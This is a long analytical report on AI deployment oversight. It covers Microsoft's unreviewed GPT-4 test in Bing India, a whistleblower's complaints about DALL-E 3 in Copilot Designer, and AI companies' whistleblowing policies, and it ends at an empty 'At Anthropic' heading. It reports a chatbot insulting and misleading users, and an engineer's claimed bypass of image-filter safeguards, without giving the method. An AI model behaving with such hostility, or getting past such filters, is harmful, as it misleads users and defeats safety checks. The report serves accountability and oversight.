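Campbell testified for Musk on 7 May 2026 in his case against Altman. She had joined OpenAI in 2021 and left in 2024, after the company disbanded her team, which studied how to prepare for AGI. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026) reports that she cited the test in India as an example of OpenAI's shift from research to products, because Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 there before the DSB evaluated it. NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny* gives the same account. She reportedly added that this model posed no great risk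 but that the precedent mattered.

Her testimony is the only sworn evidence about the test that has received much notice, and it agrees with what Microsoft had already admitted. Neither account explains how she knew about the test. She worked at OpenAI throughout the period, so she may have heard about it then, but she could also have learned of it later from colleagues or from the newspaper.

The jury also watched parts of McCauley's recorded deposition that day. Piedmont Exedra's courtroom report covers her distrust of Altman but does not mention India in connection with either witness. McCauley's conversation about "the breach" is therefore known only through a press report for now, though she has testified under oath about related matters.

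Campbell's view of the risk seems reasonable, since people complained about insults and wrong answers, and nobody has reported a serious injury from the Indian test. Her worry about the precedent concerns later models, because a team that gets approval after deploying a rude chatbot may expect the same treatment for a model that can break into computer systems.

### Whether the complaints were about GPT-4

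Many people link Gupta's complaint to the GPT-4 test and conclude that Microsoft ignored a warning about GPT-4 itself. Microsoft has never confirmed the link, so it remains an inference.

There are decent reasons to suspect a link between the complaints and the GPT-4 test. The complaints date from the same year as the test, and the chatbot's behaviour was strikingly like that of the GPT-4 version released in February 2023. If Parakhin was roughly right that Sydney had run for a year without such complaints, something may have changed in the autumn of 2022, and a new model is an obvious possible cause. Kokotajlo's account that the DSB learned of the test from reports of strange behaviour is also consistent with a link.

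But Sydney was running on older models in India anyway, and the GPT-4 test was small. Unless Microsoft gave GPT-4 to a large share of the chatbot's users, a person who complained was more likely to have used an older model. Shaw's phrase "mixed in results" is also vague. It could mean that GPT-4 supplied some answers on the search page while a different model ran the chat.

The similar behaviour isn't decisive either. Microsoft could have given old and new models the same name and much the same instructions, which would make them sound alike. A chatbot can also become abusive without GPT-4, as Tay did years earlier. The mistake about Twitter doesn't help identify the model, because Musk bought the company only in late October 2022, and any model trained before then could have got it wrong.

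The dates are too vague to settle the matter. *Sydney Bing Wikipedia article Sydney Microsoft Prometheus*, an encyclopaedia-style entry on the discussion site LessWrong, puts the start of the GPT-4 test "in the winter of 2022". If that means December, Gupta's complaint came too early to be about GPT-4, but the argument over Twitter on 5 December may have involved it.

Microsoft could probably resolve this by checking which version Gupta's account received, if it has kept the records. Until then, the connection is only plausible. The complaint was a useful warning either way, because it concerned a chatbot that Microsoft itself described as a precursor of the new Bing. But the version affects whether anyone at OpenAI should have received the complaint, since a fault in GPT-4 would have been OpenAI's business as well as Microsoft's, while a fault in an older Microsoft model might have concerned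 only Microsoft.

### What OpenAI had advised against

Madhyamam reports that OpenAI had advised against the Indian test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance. If so, Microsoft overrode its partner's objection, which is worse than forgetting a review. However, the better-documented warning seems to have been about a different decision.

In 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* and TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* repeated the report, and TheWrap dated the warning to "earlier this year", meaning 2023. The Decoder wrote more specifically that OpenAI had told Microsoft not to deploy the Bing chatbot on the unreleased GPT-4 without further training. All three relied on the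 Journal's report, so they amount to one source.

The reaction inside Microsoft also points to the launch. Some employees questioned the warning because ChatGPT was already available, according to Techzine, and ChatGPT did not come out until the end of November 2022. Their argument was weak, since ChatGPT used a different model and its release did not show that GPT-4 was ready. But Microsoft had some cause for irritation. OpenAI had given it only a few weeks' notice of ChatGPT, The Decoder reported, although Microsoft was already testing its own chatbot.

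Kokotajlo's account is hard to reconcile with the claim that OpenAI warned against the Indian test, because the DSB discovered the test only afterwards. The two could both be true if a few OpenAI engineers knew of the plan, raised objections with their contacts at Microsoft and never told the DSB. The New Yorker's reporters conducted more than 100 interviews and had internal documents, so they may have found a separate warning. Without a date or author for that warning, the claim that OpenAI advised against this particular test has weak support. The report of a warning about the launch has stronger support, though Microsoft does not seem to have confirmed it either.

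A Microsoft engineer who knew that OpenAI had objected to the flight would have had a concrete reason to question it. If OpenAI did not know about the flight, the engineer would have had to notice that an approval was missing, which is much harder.

### The "predecessor" to the safety board

Shaw also said in his first statement that a predecessor to the safety board had approved the first release based on GPT-4, in early 2023. But in its paper for the British government later that year, Microsoft dated the DSB's processes to 2021 and listed GPT-4 among the models that had gone through them.

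The two companies may have started a joint review in 2021 and only later given it the name and form of the DSB. Shaw and the paper would then be describing the same arrangement, with the paper counting the earlier years as part of the DSB's history. Or Shaw may have been mistaken. His first statement was wrong on a more important point, so it would be unwise to rely on it here.

Microsoft has confirmed that the flight began without review by the joint safety reviewers, though it is unclear what they called themselves in 2022 and how formal their rules were. Some joint body existed by early 2023 at the latest, since Shaw said even in his first account that it had approved the launch. A defender of Microsoft could cite the word "predecessor" to argue that the company cannot have bypassed a board that did not exist yet, but Shaw did not argue this when he corrected himself. In Roose's paraphrase,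 he said that "the safety board" had not reviewed the tests beforehand, and he did not suggest that it was too new to have done so.

### Who knew, and how they found out

No Microsoft employee who ran the GPT-4 test appears to have spoken about it publicly. Parakhin, Scott and Ribas talked about Sydney or the new Bing in early 2023, and Sarah Bird, who led responsible-AI engineering for new models, has described trying the OpenAI model during early joint red-teaming. None of them is known to have explained how the test in India came to start without a review. Shaw confirmed this as a spokesman, after others had looked into it.

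The people with the best evidence have been silent, and the public account comes mainly from OpenAI staff who knew less. At Microsoft, whoever set up the test must have known which model it used, because they had to connect the model to Bing and choose the users. They may not have known whether the DSB had approved the test. The support agent saw the complaint but apparently didn't know the chatbot existed. On the evidence so far, none of them told the DSB.

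The table uses "confirmed" for what Microsoft has acknowledged, "sworn" for testimony, "reported" for what people have said publicly or to the press, and "inferred" for conclusions from other facts.

| Who | When | What they knew | Route | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing staff who set up the flight | 2022, before it began | An early GPT-4 model was in the test | Their own work | Inferred from Microsoft's confirmation |
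| Users in India | 23 November 2022 at the latest | The chatbot was hostile or wrong, but not which model it used | Their own conversations | Reported; the link to GPT-4 is inferred |
| Microsoft's support agent | Shortly after Gupta's post | A user had complained about a chatbot | Microsoft's forum | Reported; her ignorance of the chatbot is inferred |
| Some OpenAI employees | Uncertain, probably 2022 | They believed that Bing was testing GPT-4 | Unknown | Reported by Roose |
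| The DSB | After the test had begun | Microsoft had run the test without its review | Reports of strange behaviour by Bing, according to Kokotajlo | Lack of prior review confirmed; route reported |
| Altman | Unknown | Unclear; he did not mention the test to the directors | Unknown | Reported |
| McCauley | After a directors' meeting, probably in the winter of 2022 | There had been a "breach" in India | A question from an OpenAI employee | Reported by The New Yorker |
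| Parakhin | February 2023, for the complaints | His team had missed some negative feedback | Probably the publicity about the forum thread | His own statements; the route is inferred |
| Kokotajlo | Between 2022 and June 2024 | The test had gone ahead without the DSB's approval | Somebody told him | Reported, second-hand |
| Hilton | Unknown | The incident had drawn little reaction | Unknown, perhaps colleagues at OpenAI | Reported |
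| Campbell | By May 2026, possibly much earlier | GPT-4 was in use in India before the DSB had evaluated it | Unknown | Sworn |
| Microsoft's press office | After the Times article of June 2024 | The flight had taken place, and approval had come later | "More research" inside the company | Confirmed |
| The public | June 2024 | Kokotajlo's account, then Microsoft's denial and reversal | The New York Times | Confirmed in part |

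## A Microsoft engineer's complaint about an OpenAI image model

Nobody at Microsoft is known to have objected in writing to the Indian test. A year later Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at the company, objected to a different OpenAI model, DALL-E 3, in a series of letters that are now public. DALL-E 3 makes pictures from written descriptions. OpenAI offered it through ChatGPT and its API, and Microsoft built its image generator, Copilot Designer, on the model.

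Jones worked on AI products for Microsoft's retail customers, according to an Associated Press story in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *Microsoft engineer sounds alarm on AI image-generator to US officials* (2024). He did not see DALL-E 3 before its public release in October 2023. He tested it on his own initiative about two months later, as any customer could have. Unlike customers, he could also report what he found to managers and through internal systems.

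Most of the record comes from Jones himself, mainly from *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), his letter to Microsoft's directors with his earlier letters attached. Microsoft and OpenAI have confirmed that he reported a problem and that OpenAI looked into it, but they dispute that his method worked. In their published statements, they do not address what he says Microsoft's lawyers did.

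### Two reports in nine days

Jones had found what he called a security vulnerability, which let him bypass some of the guardrails meant to stop DALL-E 3 from making harmful images. On 1 December 2023 he told his leadership team, who instructed him to file it in Report It Now, Microsoft's internal system for security incidents.

Jones received an answer the same day and later gave the text to GeekWire. The responder said that the team watched Microsoft's corporate network and user accounts for cyber threats, that neither seemed to be affected, and that Jones could send feedback through OpenAI's website. The message ended, "I am proceeding with case closure."

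That was reasonable for a network security team, since a flaw in an image model doesn't give intruders access to the network. But the responder did not mention passing the report to the people who ran Microsoft's own image generator.

Jones showed the reply to his leadership team, and on 9 December he submitted the details through OpenAI's website. He says he heard nothing back. Microsoft later said it had "encouraged" him to use OpenAI's standard channels because the report concerned an OpenAI product, and that one of its senior product leaders had also shared his feedback with OpenAI. Microsoft did not say when the feedback was shared, so OpenAI may have had the report from both Jones and Microsoft in early December.

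### The letter to OpenAI's directors

On the morning of 14 December Jones posted an open letter on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. He addressed it to Bret Taylor, Lawrence Summers and Adam D'Angelo, who then made up OpenAI's board, and to Microsoft, which had an observer on that board. Only D'Angelo of the three had been a director when the board dismissed Altman a month earlier.

Jones urged them to suspend DALL-E 3 at once, both in OpenAI's products and through its API, and to review every stage of its development, starting with the training data. He thought adding filters to a dangerous model after training was not enough. He wrote that the vulnerability still worked that morning, but he did not explain how to use it. He said the opinions were his own and not Microsoft's.

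Jones promptly told his leadership team about the post, partly because Microsoft was an observer on the board he was writing to. According to Jones, his manager soon told him that the legal department demanded he delete it immediately and that an email explaining why would follow. Jones deleted it. He wrote in January that he had never received the explanation, despite asking repeatedly, and in March that the lawyers still refused to communicate with him directly.

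Microsoft may have wanted to keep the flaw quiet until somebody fixed it, as companies generally do, or worried that readers would take its engineer's post for the company's view despite his disclaimer. Both reasons are guesses without the lawyers' explanation.

Jones does not seem to have sent the letter to OpenAI's directors privately, and in March he still did not know whether Microsoft had passed it on. He asked Microsoft's directors to investigate whether the lawyers had interfered with OpenAI's board. His evidence does not quite establish interference, because the order to delete his public post did not forbid him to write to the directors. Still, an employee who had just received that order might well hesitate to email them the same letter.

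### Congress, the attorney general and the companies' replies

In late January 2024, sexually explicit deepfakes (fake images made to look real) of the singer Taylor Swift spread on the social network X. The news site 404 Media traced them to a Telegram group whose members used tools including Microsoft Designer, another product built partly on DALL-E 3. Microsoft said it had found no evidence that Designer made the images, according to Neowin's *A Microsoft AI engineer claims he found security guardrail issues*, but it strengthened the safeguards.

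On 30 January Jones wrote to Senators Patty Murray and Maria Cantwell, Representative Adam Smith, and Bob Ferguson, the attorney general of Washington state, where Microsoft has its headquarters. He called the Swift images an example of the abuse he had been worried about. He asked the four to look into the risks of image generators and how the companies that built and sold them were run. He also wanted the government to create a system that let employees report AI risks and track their reports without fear of retaliation.

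GeekWire obtained the letter that day and asked both companies about it. Microsoft said it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and had recommended that Jones use its "robust internal reporting channels" so that it could validate and test his concerns before he made them public. It said it had reviewed what he sent and concluded that his techniques "did not bypass our safety filters" in its image products, and that it was contacting him about any remaining concerns. In a later update, Microsoft added its account of the referral and said OpenAI had investigated right away.

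OpenAI said it had investigated the report immediately and confirmed that "the technique he shared does not bypass our safety systems." It said it had tried to filter the most explicit sexual and violent material out of the training data, and that it used image classifiers, programs that sort pictures by content, to steer the model away from harmful results. It said ChatGPT and the DALL-E API had further protections, such as declining requests that named a public figure. OpenAI also said it refused messages that broke its policies, checked every image before the user saw it, and had outside experts test the system for misuse.

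Jones answered that evening that he had used Microsoft's internal process, and he produced the case-closure message as proof. He said that as of five o'clock that day, nobody at Microsoft had contacted him to discuss his concerns. He told GeekWire that he considered himself a whistleblower and would seek legal protection if he needed it, though the law might not have given him any.

### Whether the safeguards failed

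Jones claimed to have got past "some of the content filtering safeguards", while the companies denied that he had got past their safety systems or filters. These claims do not quite contradict each other. An image generator can check the request, steer the model and check the finished picture, so a method might get past one check and fail at the next. However, Jones wrote that he could use the vulnerability to create disturbing, violent images, which suggests that at least some pictures got through every check.

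The method may also have worked in early December but failed when someone tested it later. Neither company gave the date of its test or published the results. Outsiders cannot resolve this without those records, but the companies had good reason not to publish a full account of a possible way to bypass their filters.

Jones's wider complaint, which did not depend on the method, was that DALL-E 3 added harmful content to pictures even when the request was harmless. OpenAI had already acknowledged part of this in the model's system card on 3 October 2023. In passages Jones quoted, the company wrote that an early version could occasionally produce suggestive images in response to innocent requests, and that the problem was most noticeable in images of women.

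Jones reported that the same fault persisted in Copilot Designer months later. Tom's Hardware reporters also got many offensive pictures when they tried the tool for *Microsoft engineer begs FTC to stop Copilot's offensive image generator*. The companies' January findings about his method did not address this complaint.

Axios' *Whistleblowers call out AI's flaws* (2024) noted that some of Jones's examples seemed less dangerous than others, and that many resembled pictures people can easily find on social media. Microsoft told Axios that it had dedicated red teams and that Jones belonged to none of them. That was relevant to his role, but not to whether the product made the pictures.

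### From the model to the product

In February Jones met staff of the Senate's commerce committee and turned his attention to Copilot Designer. On 14 February he posted in an internal Microsoft forum called Senior Leader Connection, asking the company to withdraw the product while it fixed what he saw as systemic problems. But he respected the team's work, thought the way OpenAI had trained the model made their job harder, and said the tool was fairly good at catching blood and widespread gun violence. The post had more than 70,000 views by early March.

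He also met senior managers responsible for the product. When Microsoft would not withdraw it, he suggested instead adding a warning to the product and raising the age rating of the Android app, which Microsoft had rated as suitable for everyone, to 17 and over. By his account, Microsoft did neither. Meanwhile, it had used the line "Anyone. Anywhere. Any device." to advertise Copilot during the Super Bowl.

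On 6 March Jones sent two more letters, including one to Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition. He asked the FTC to help educate the public, especially parents and teachers, about the product's risks. According to a CNN report carried by WHDH, he also posted this letter on LinkedIn. There is no report that Microsoft asked him to take it down.

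The other letter went to the committee of Microsoft's directors that dealt with environmental, social and public policy matters. Jones included a link to more than 200 images and asked for independent reviews of three things:

- the legal department's demand that he delete his letter to OpenAI's directors
- management's decision to keep marketing AI products without telling consumers, including children, about known risks
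- Microsoft's procedures and training for reports about its AI products.

O'Brien (2024) reported in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* that the FTC confirmed receiving Jones's letter but would not comment further. Microsoft said it appreciated Jones's effort to study and test its technology, and repeated that it had recommended its internal channels. Frank Shaw, the spokesman who later corrected the company's account of the Indian test, added that Microsoft had arranged meetings for Jones with product leaders and the Office of Responsible AI (Roth, *Microsoft AI engineer warns FTC about Copilot Designer safety concerns*). This is consistent with Jones's own account of meeting the managers.

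Microsoft's directors do not appear to have published a reply, and neither Ferguson nor the three members of Congress appear to have announced an inquiry. However, the meeting with Senate staff suggests that someone in Congress took an interest.

### What Microsoft changed

Within days of the March letters, Microsoft blocked some of the requests that Jones had made public. The Decoder, citing CNBC, reported that the tool refused to show children or teenagers with assault rifles and warned users that they could lose access after repeated violations. It still produced images of violent car crashes and Disney characters.

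Microsoft told CNBC on 8 March, in a statement quoted by Neowin, that it was "putting additional controls in place" to strengthen its filters and reduce misuse. It did not credit Jones, but the timing and the choice of requests make it very likely that his letters, or the press coverage of them, prompted the change. Jones had reported the rifle images internally before 14 February, and he complained in his post that day that Microsoft still had not fixed the problem.

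Blocking particular wording is a limited repair because it doesn't change the model, and a differently worded request may produce a similar picture. But Microsoft could do it quickly and without OpenAI's help.

### Where the report stalled

OpenAI owned and trained DALL-E 3, while Microsoft owned Copilot Designer and could filter its output or withdraw it. Jones told O'Brien that the "core issue" was in OpenAI's model, but that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of the problems he had found in Microsoft's product. If he was right, Microsoft could have prevented much of the harm without waiting for OpenAI to retrain the model.

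OpenAI, which he had been advised to contact, could therefore fix the cause of the problem but not necessarily suspend Copilot Designer. In December he asked OpenAI to suspend DALL-E 3 in its own products and its API. It is unclear whether that would have affected Copilot Designer, since Microsoft might have been running its own copy of the model under licence.

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI had an email address for questions and concerns, which Jones found went to five employees. He wrote in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* that people who used it received no tracking number and had no known deadline for an answer. According to Jones, a senior leader for Copilot Designer told him privately that the office did not forward reports about the product to the leader's team. Microsoft does not seem to have confirmed or denied this account.

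Microsoft could fairly object that Jones went public after only two weeks. He may have posted on LinkedIn before contacting the Office of Responsible AI, since his letters do not date his first report to that office. But his managers had sent him to Report It Now, which suggests that they did not know the right place to report the problem either.

Jones did not mention the DSB in any of these letters, and he may not have known about it. The DSB was meant to review frontier models before release, and DALL-E 3 was an image model already in public use. His complaint may therefore have fallen outside the DSB's scope, even though the DSB was a joint body and the fault was in an OpenAI model that appeared in a Microsoft product.

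Nobody Jones wrote to appears to have been obliged to answer him. His managers could ask him to report to OpenAI, but they could not make OpenAI reply. OpenAI's directors had no evident duty to respond to another company's employee, and the FTC could receive his letter without promising to investigate. The fullest answers he got from either company were statements to journalists.

### Jones and the complaint since then

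Jones was probably not dismissed over his complaint. *Shane Jones*, by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which helps people at AI companies raise concerns, describes him as a principal software engineering manager at Microsoft who tests AI products in his spare time. A list of cases that AIWI updated in March 2026 also places him at Microsoft. This doesn't rule out smaller penalties, such as a lost promotion. It is not publicly known whether he had a lawyer.

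According to AIWI, Microsoft never took Copilot Designer off the market but updated some of its safety features. AIWI drew on public sources and did not ask the companies to check its account. AIWI also counted "a public acknowledgement from OpenAI" among the results when it announced its case studies. That description is generous if it refers to OpenAI's January 2024 statement, because OpenAI acknowledged receiving the report but rejected its main technical claim.

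The FTC does not appear to have announced any action on the complaint. In February 2026 it was investigating Microsoft, and the inquiry covered Copilot. But Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) describes a competition case about whether the company illegally monopolises business software, and does not connect it to Jones.

His request for a better way to track AI problems may still be relevant. In September 2026, contractors who grade Copilot's answers said they routinely had to assess sexually explicit material without warning (Endicott, 2026, *Microsoft Copilot prompt reviewers report being flooded with explicit images*). Apparently nobody asks them to flag the requests Copilot is answering.

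## Which company hotlines accept reports about a partner

A Microsoft engineer who found a fault in an OpenAI model today would have better options than Jones had in 2023, when his managers sent him to a network security team. OpenAI published its policy for raising concerns in 2024 and has since revised it, and Microsoft added a category for concerns about technology to its reporting portal in November 2025. But companies write these policies mainly for their own workers, and they explain much less about what happens when a worker at one company reports a problem at another.

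### Five companies' policies

OpenAI has published the most detail. The current version of its Raising Concerns Policy is dated 12 January (OpenAI, 2026). Its Supplier Code of Conduct, updated on 15 October, opens that policy's hotline to workers at some other companies (OpenAI, 2026).

Microsoft takes most complaints through one website, the Integrity Portal. Microsoft's published, undated rules of procedure for the portal refer to a German law on human rights in supply chains but also cover other subjects. A separate Microsoft page, *How to report a concern*, sets out the ban on retaliation.

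Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a narrower whistleblowing policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that it covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found in *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) that Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, had no public whistleblowing policy in November 2025 and had not explained why. It also found that Google's general Code of Conduct gives employees and the "extended workforce", roughly its contractors and temporary staff, ways to raise concerns. Amazon does not appear to have published a policy on AI safety concerns, so much of its row in the table is blank.

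| Company and date | Who may report | AI safety or a skipped review | Anonymity | Who receives the report | Freedom from retaliation for non-employees | Passing it to the other company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (rules undated; new category November 2025; web page as of July 2026) | "Anyone can make reports"; Microsoft announced the new category to employees | Breaches of policies on developing and deploying technology; no mention of a skipped review | Yes, where local law permits | A central team at Microsoft | Unclear; one page refers to "an employee", another to "someone" | No stated route to a developer |
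| OpenAI (policy 12 January 2026; supplier code 15 October 2026) | Its own workers, "anyone else providing services to OpenAI", and suppliers' workers | Both; the list includes "launch processes" | Yes | Compliance team | Yes for people providing services; suppliers must not retaliate against their own workers | No stated route to a partner |
| Anthropic (policy December 2025) | People working for Anthropic; users have a separate safety address | Breaches of the RSP, so a skipped review counts if the RSP required it | Unclear for outsiders | Unclear for a partner's report | No evident promise to a partner's staff | No evident route |
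| Google (as described in November 2025) | Employees and the extended workforce | Unclear | Unclear | Several internal contacts | Yes for the extended workforce | No evident route |
| Amazon (late 2026) | Unclear for outsiders | No public policy on AI concerns evident | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No evident route |

OpenAI's phrase about people "providing services" could cover some partner staff but not others. A Microsoft engineer who maintains the servers OpenAI rents is arguably providing a service to OpenAI, but a colleague who builds a search product on an OpenAI model is not. That colleague is more likely to notice a launch without a review.

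OpenAI also handles misconduct reports and AI safety reports differently. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and, barring unusual circumstances, give an update within 30 days. Investigators collect documents and interview people. For an AI safety concern, the Compliance team and relevant experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They can take the matter to senior leaders, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee, but under the policy, this review is not a formal investigation.

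A skipped review could count as either an AI safety concern or misconduct. OpenAI lists gaps in launch processes under AI safety, but it treats an intentional breach of its own safety policies as misconduct. It also asks for reports of misconduct by outside companies, "such as suppliers or partners", so an OpenAI employee who thinks Microsoft broke an agreed rule can report Microsoft to OpenAI. The employee has some reason to call the problem misconduct, since misconduct reports come with a timetable and an investigator.

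OpenAI states that it has no access to the technical data that could identify an anonymous reporter, and it can send the reporter questions through the hotline without learning their name. But if only six people can see the settings of a live test, the details of the report may still identify the reporter.

A promise against retaliation is worth most when it comes from the employer of the person making the report. OpenAI can discipline its own managers but has no direct power over Microsoft's. Microsoft's wording is also inconsistent. On one page, Microsoft threatens to discipline anyone who retaliates against "someone" for raising a compliance concern, but in the equivalent passage on its page about how to report a concern, it writes "an employee". The first wording might cover an OpenAI engineer who complained to Microsoft, but OpenAI would be the company able to dismiss that engineer.

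None of the five companies has published a procedure for sending a report to the developer or partner it concerns. Microsoft comes closest, with a central team that works out which subsidiary or supplier a report affects and forwards it to the "responsible authority", but the example in the rules is an office within a subsidiary. OpenAI shares information about misconduct and safety reports only with people who need to know it, which protects reporters but could also make staff hesitate to tell another company about a problem.

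### How Microsoft came to widen its portal

Microsoft widened its portal after a dispute over a customer of its Azure cloud. Employees and activists, including the group No Azure for Apartheid, repeatedly protested against Israel's use of Microsoft's technology in the war in Gaza. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian published an investigation into how Israeli military intelligence used Azure to store and analyse large numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls.

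Microsoft announced a review on 15 August. On 25 September, its president told employees that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of Israel's defence ministry (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). GeekWire reported that Microsoft had found evidence for parts of The Guardian's account and cut off some cloud and AI services to Unit 8200, a military intelligence agency.

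Microsoft also dismissed several employees who had taken part in protests, some of them after a sit-in at Smith's office in August. It said they had broken company policies. Its ban on retaliation covers people who raise concerns in good faith, and Microsoft could argue that this doesn't include occupying an office. But that distinction may not be very reassuring to a colleague deciding whether to file a report.

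In November, Microsoft added a section called "Trusted Technology Review" to its Integrity Portal, according to a memo from Smith to employees that GeekWire published in full. Employees could use it to report practices they believed might violate the company's policies on "the development and deployment of our technology". They could stay anonymous, and Microsoft's usual non-retaliation policy applied. Smith also said that Microsoft was strengthening the checks it makes before signing contracts that raise human rights questions.

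Halverson's *Pressured on Israel work, Microsoft asks employees to flag violations*, in The Seattle Times, reported the same change and called the portal an internal site for employees. Microsoft's published rules, however, let anyone file a report through the portal. It is unclear whether Microsoft intends outsiders to use the new section.

Smith linked the change directly to the review of Azure. Employees had been protesting for months, yet the review he described began with a newspaper article. Microsoft has not published how many employees had already used the portal to complain about Israel's use of Azure, so it is hard to know whether the old channel failed or staff distrusted it and complained elsewhere. SendTech Times, a weak source, later reported that Microsoft would give staff more guidance on acceptable uses of its technology and urge them to raise concerns.

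These employees objected to how a customer was using a cloud service, and no new model was involved. Cloud companies ordinarily don't let staff see customers' stored files, so an Azure engineer might know how much storage an army rents but not what is in it. Staff who run a live test see much more of how the model behaves, so they would probably have better evidence of a fault.

The new section's wording is broad enough to cover model launches. "Deployment of our technology" would naturally include a test in Bing, even if the underlying model came from OpenAI. It fits a release by OpenAI on its own website less naturally. The report should also concern a possible breach of Microsoft's policies, so an engineer who thinks a launch is dangerous but permitted may have trouble fitting that concern into the category.

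Microsoft could act on the Azure findings because it ran the services it disabled. It could also stop a test in one of its own products, but it could not remove a model from ChatGPT. A newspaper investigation prompted the Azure review, but a small test of an unannounced model may attract no outside attention until it is over, as happened in India.

### When a supplier code opens the hotline

Large companies often set minimum standards for the businesses they buy from, usually on matters such as wages, bribery and workplace safety. These supplier codes can also allow a worker at one company to report to another.

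OpenAI's code applies to suppliers, partners and staffing agencies that provide goods or services to it or act on its behalf, and to their subcontractors. Workers at these companies may report "Concerns involving OpenAI or OpenAI-related work" through OpenAI's Integrity Line, anonymously or by name. Suppliers must not prevent or discourage workers from going directly to OpenAI or a government authority. They must also run their own reporting channels and let temporary and subcontracted workers use them.

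The code mentions cloud and data-centre services, so its wording appears to cover Microsoft and Amazon when they rent computers to OpenAI. It is less certain whether they have accepted the code, because it supplements a supplier's contract without replacing it, and companies of that size usually negotiate their own terms.

OpenAI's supplier code fits less well when OpenAI is the supplier, as it would be if Microsoft licensed an OpenAI model and put it in a search engine. Meera, the invented engineer from earlier sections, could argue that the code still applies because she does "OpenAI-related work", and she might well be able to submit her complaint through the reporting form. But Microsoft could answer that the code covers what Microsoft sells to OpenAI, not Microsoft's own products.

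The code forbids suppliers from punishing anyone who in good faith reports a violation of the law or of the code. This may not protect an engineer who reports only that a model seems dangerous, since that may not be a violation of either.

A worker at an outside testing company could be in a stronger position. If her manager removed an alarming result from an evaluation before sending it to OpenAI, she would be reporting a breach of the code, which forbids suppliers to conceal "safety-relevant defects" in the evaluations and technical services they provide.

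OpenAI may take "appropriate action" against a supplier that persistently breaks the rules. It could end a small testing company's contract fairly easily, but it could hardly stop using Azure if Microsoft mistreated one engineer.

Microsoft also has a supplier code, and under its complaint rules the company invites reports of breaches. If Microsoft counts OpenAI or Anthropic as a supplier of models, an outsider could use the portal to report that developer for breaking the code. The portal is open to any type of concern, so it could accept the complaint even if Microsoft doesn't count the developer as a supplier.

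### Checks and help from outside

Some groups have tried to make the companies publish their policies. AIWI argues that without publication, nobody can tell whether the internal systems work. It also says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their employer's policy. More than 35 signatories have joined its campaign.

OpenAI first published its policy in October 2024. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* noted that this followed a damaging public dispute and questioned how much of the document was public relations. AIWI and a group of experts then assessed that version and gave their findings to OpenAI's leaders. In January 2026, AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* called the revised policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. AIWI had contributed to the revision, so its praise is not fully independent, but its account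 of what was missing should be well informed.

Competition may help too. Drew suggested in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that OpenAI's revision could put pressure on other AI companies. Anthropic's policy had been public for only about a month at that point.

For *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), the Future of Life Institute used a questionnaire, which let it ask about policies that companies keep private. It asked whether companies protect people who report in good faith without being certain of a violation, and all four recorded answers were yes. It also asked whether the protection extended beyond current employees, for example to former staff and contractors, which is closer to what a partner's engineer needs to know. However, companies describe their own rules in such a survey, and their answers don't show how managers treat people who report.

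Outside organisations also help individual workers. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers and works with AIWI's Contact Hub, advises people to find a lawyer before they speak up, even if they plan to stay anonymous. AIWI counted more anonymous disclosures in a single year than named cases in nearly a decade, though people may also have become better at finding and recording such disclosures. A partner's engineer can get this kind of advice whichever company employs her, but an adviser cannot make either company stop a test.

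### A live test begins without the agreed review

Suppose Meera works on a Microsoft product that uses OpenAI's models. The two companies have agreed in writing that a joint committee must review each new model before any customer sees it. She notices that several thousand users in one country already have a test version of the product running on a model OpenAI has not released. She can't find the committee's approval, but she doesn't know whether someone skipped the review or just forgot to file the paperwork.

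#### At Microsoft

Meera opens the Integrity Portal and selects "Trusted Technology Review". She gives the flight's number and start date, the model version, and where she looked for an approval. The company's non-retaliation policy covers her as an employee, and she may leave out her name.

Her report goes to Microsoft's central team. If Microsoft's own policies require the joint review, she has described a possible breach of those policies. If only the contract with OpenAI requires it, the team must decide whether breaking that contract also breaks company policy. The portal accepts other kinds of concern, so nobody should reject the report just because she chose the wrong category.

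Under its published rules, Microsoft acknowledges a report within seven days and generally establishes the facts within three months, but the flight may be over in two weeks. The central team could ask the product group to pause the flight sooner, but the rules require immediate action only when an investigation finds a current or imminent human rights or environmental violation. The rules don't instruct the team to tell OpenAI. The report stops with the central team unless someone there decides to contact OpenAI or the product group.

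#### At OpenAI

Meera could send the same details to OpenAI's Integrity Line, since OpenAI wants to hear about gaps in launch processes and misconduct by partners. However, she may not qualify to use the line, because building a Microsoft product is not obviously a service to OpenAI.

If OpenAI regarded Meera as part of its extended workforce, a footnote to the misconduct rules would also apply to her. Under that footnote, such workers are to report to their main employer first, unless the matter involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. Meera does not know whether anyone at OpenAI helped to set up the flight, so unless it was an emergency, she might have to report to Microsoft first. Microsoft would then inform OpenAI "as appropriate".

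If the Compliance team accepts her report as an AI safety concern, it can consult experts and escalate the report as far as the directors' safety committee. Somebody at OpenAI would then know about the flight, which reporting to Microsoft doesn't guarantee. To act on the report, OpenAI would probably have to name the flight to Microsoft, which might then guess who reported it. The people at OpenAI who receive the report can object under the contract, but they may have no technical way to switch off a test on Microsoft's servers.

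#### At Anthropic

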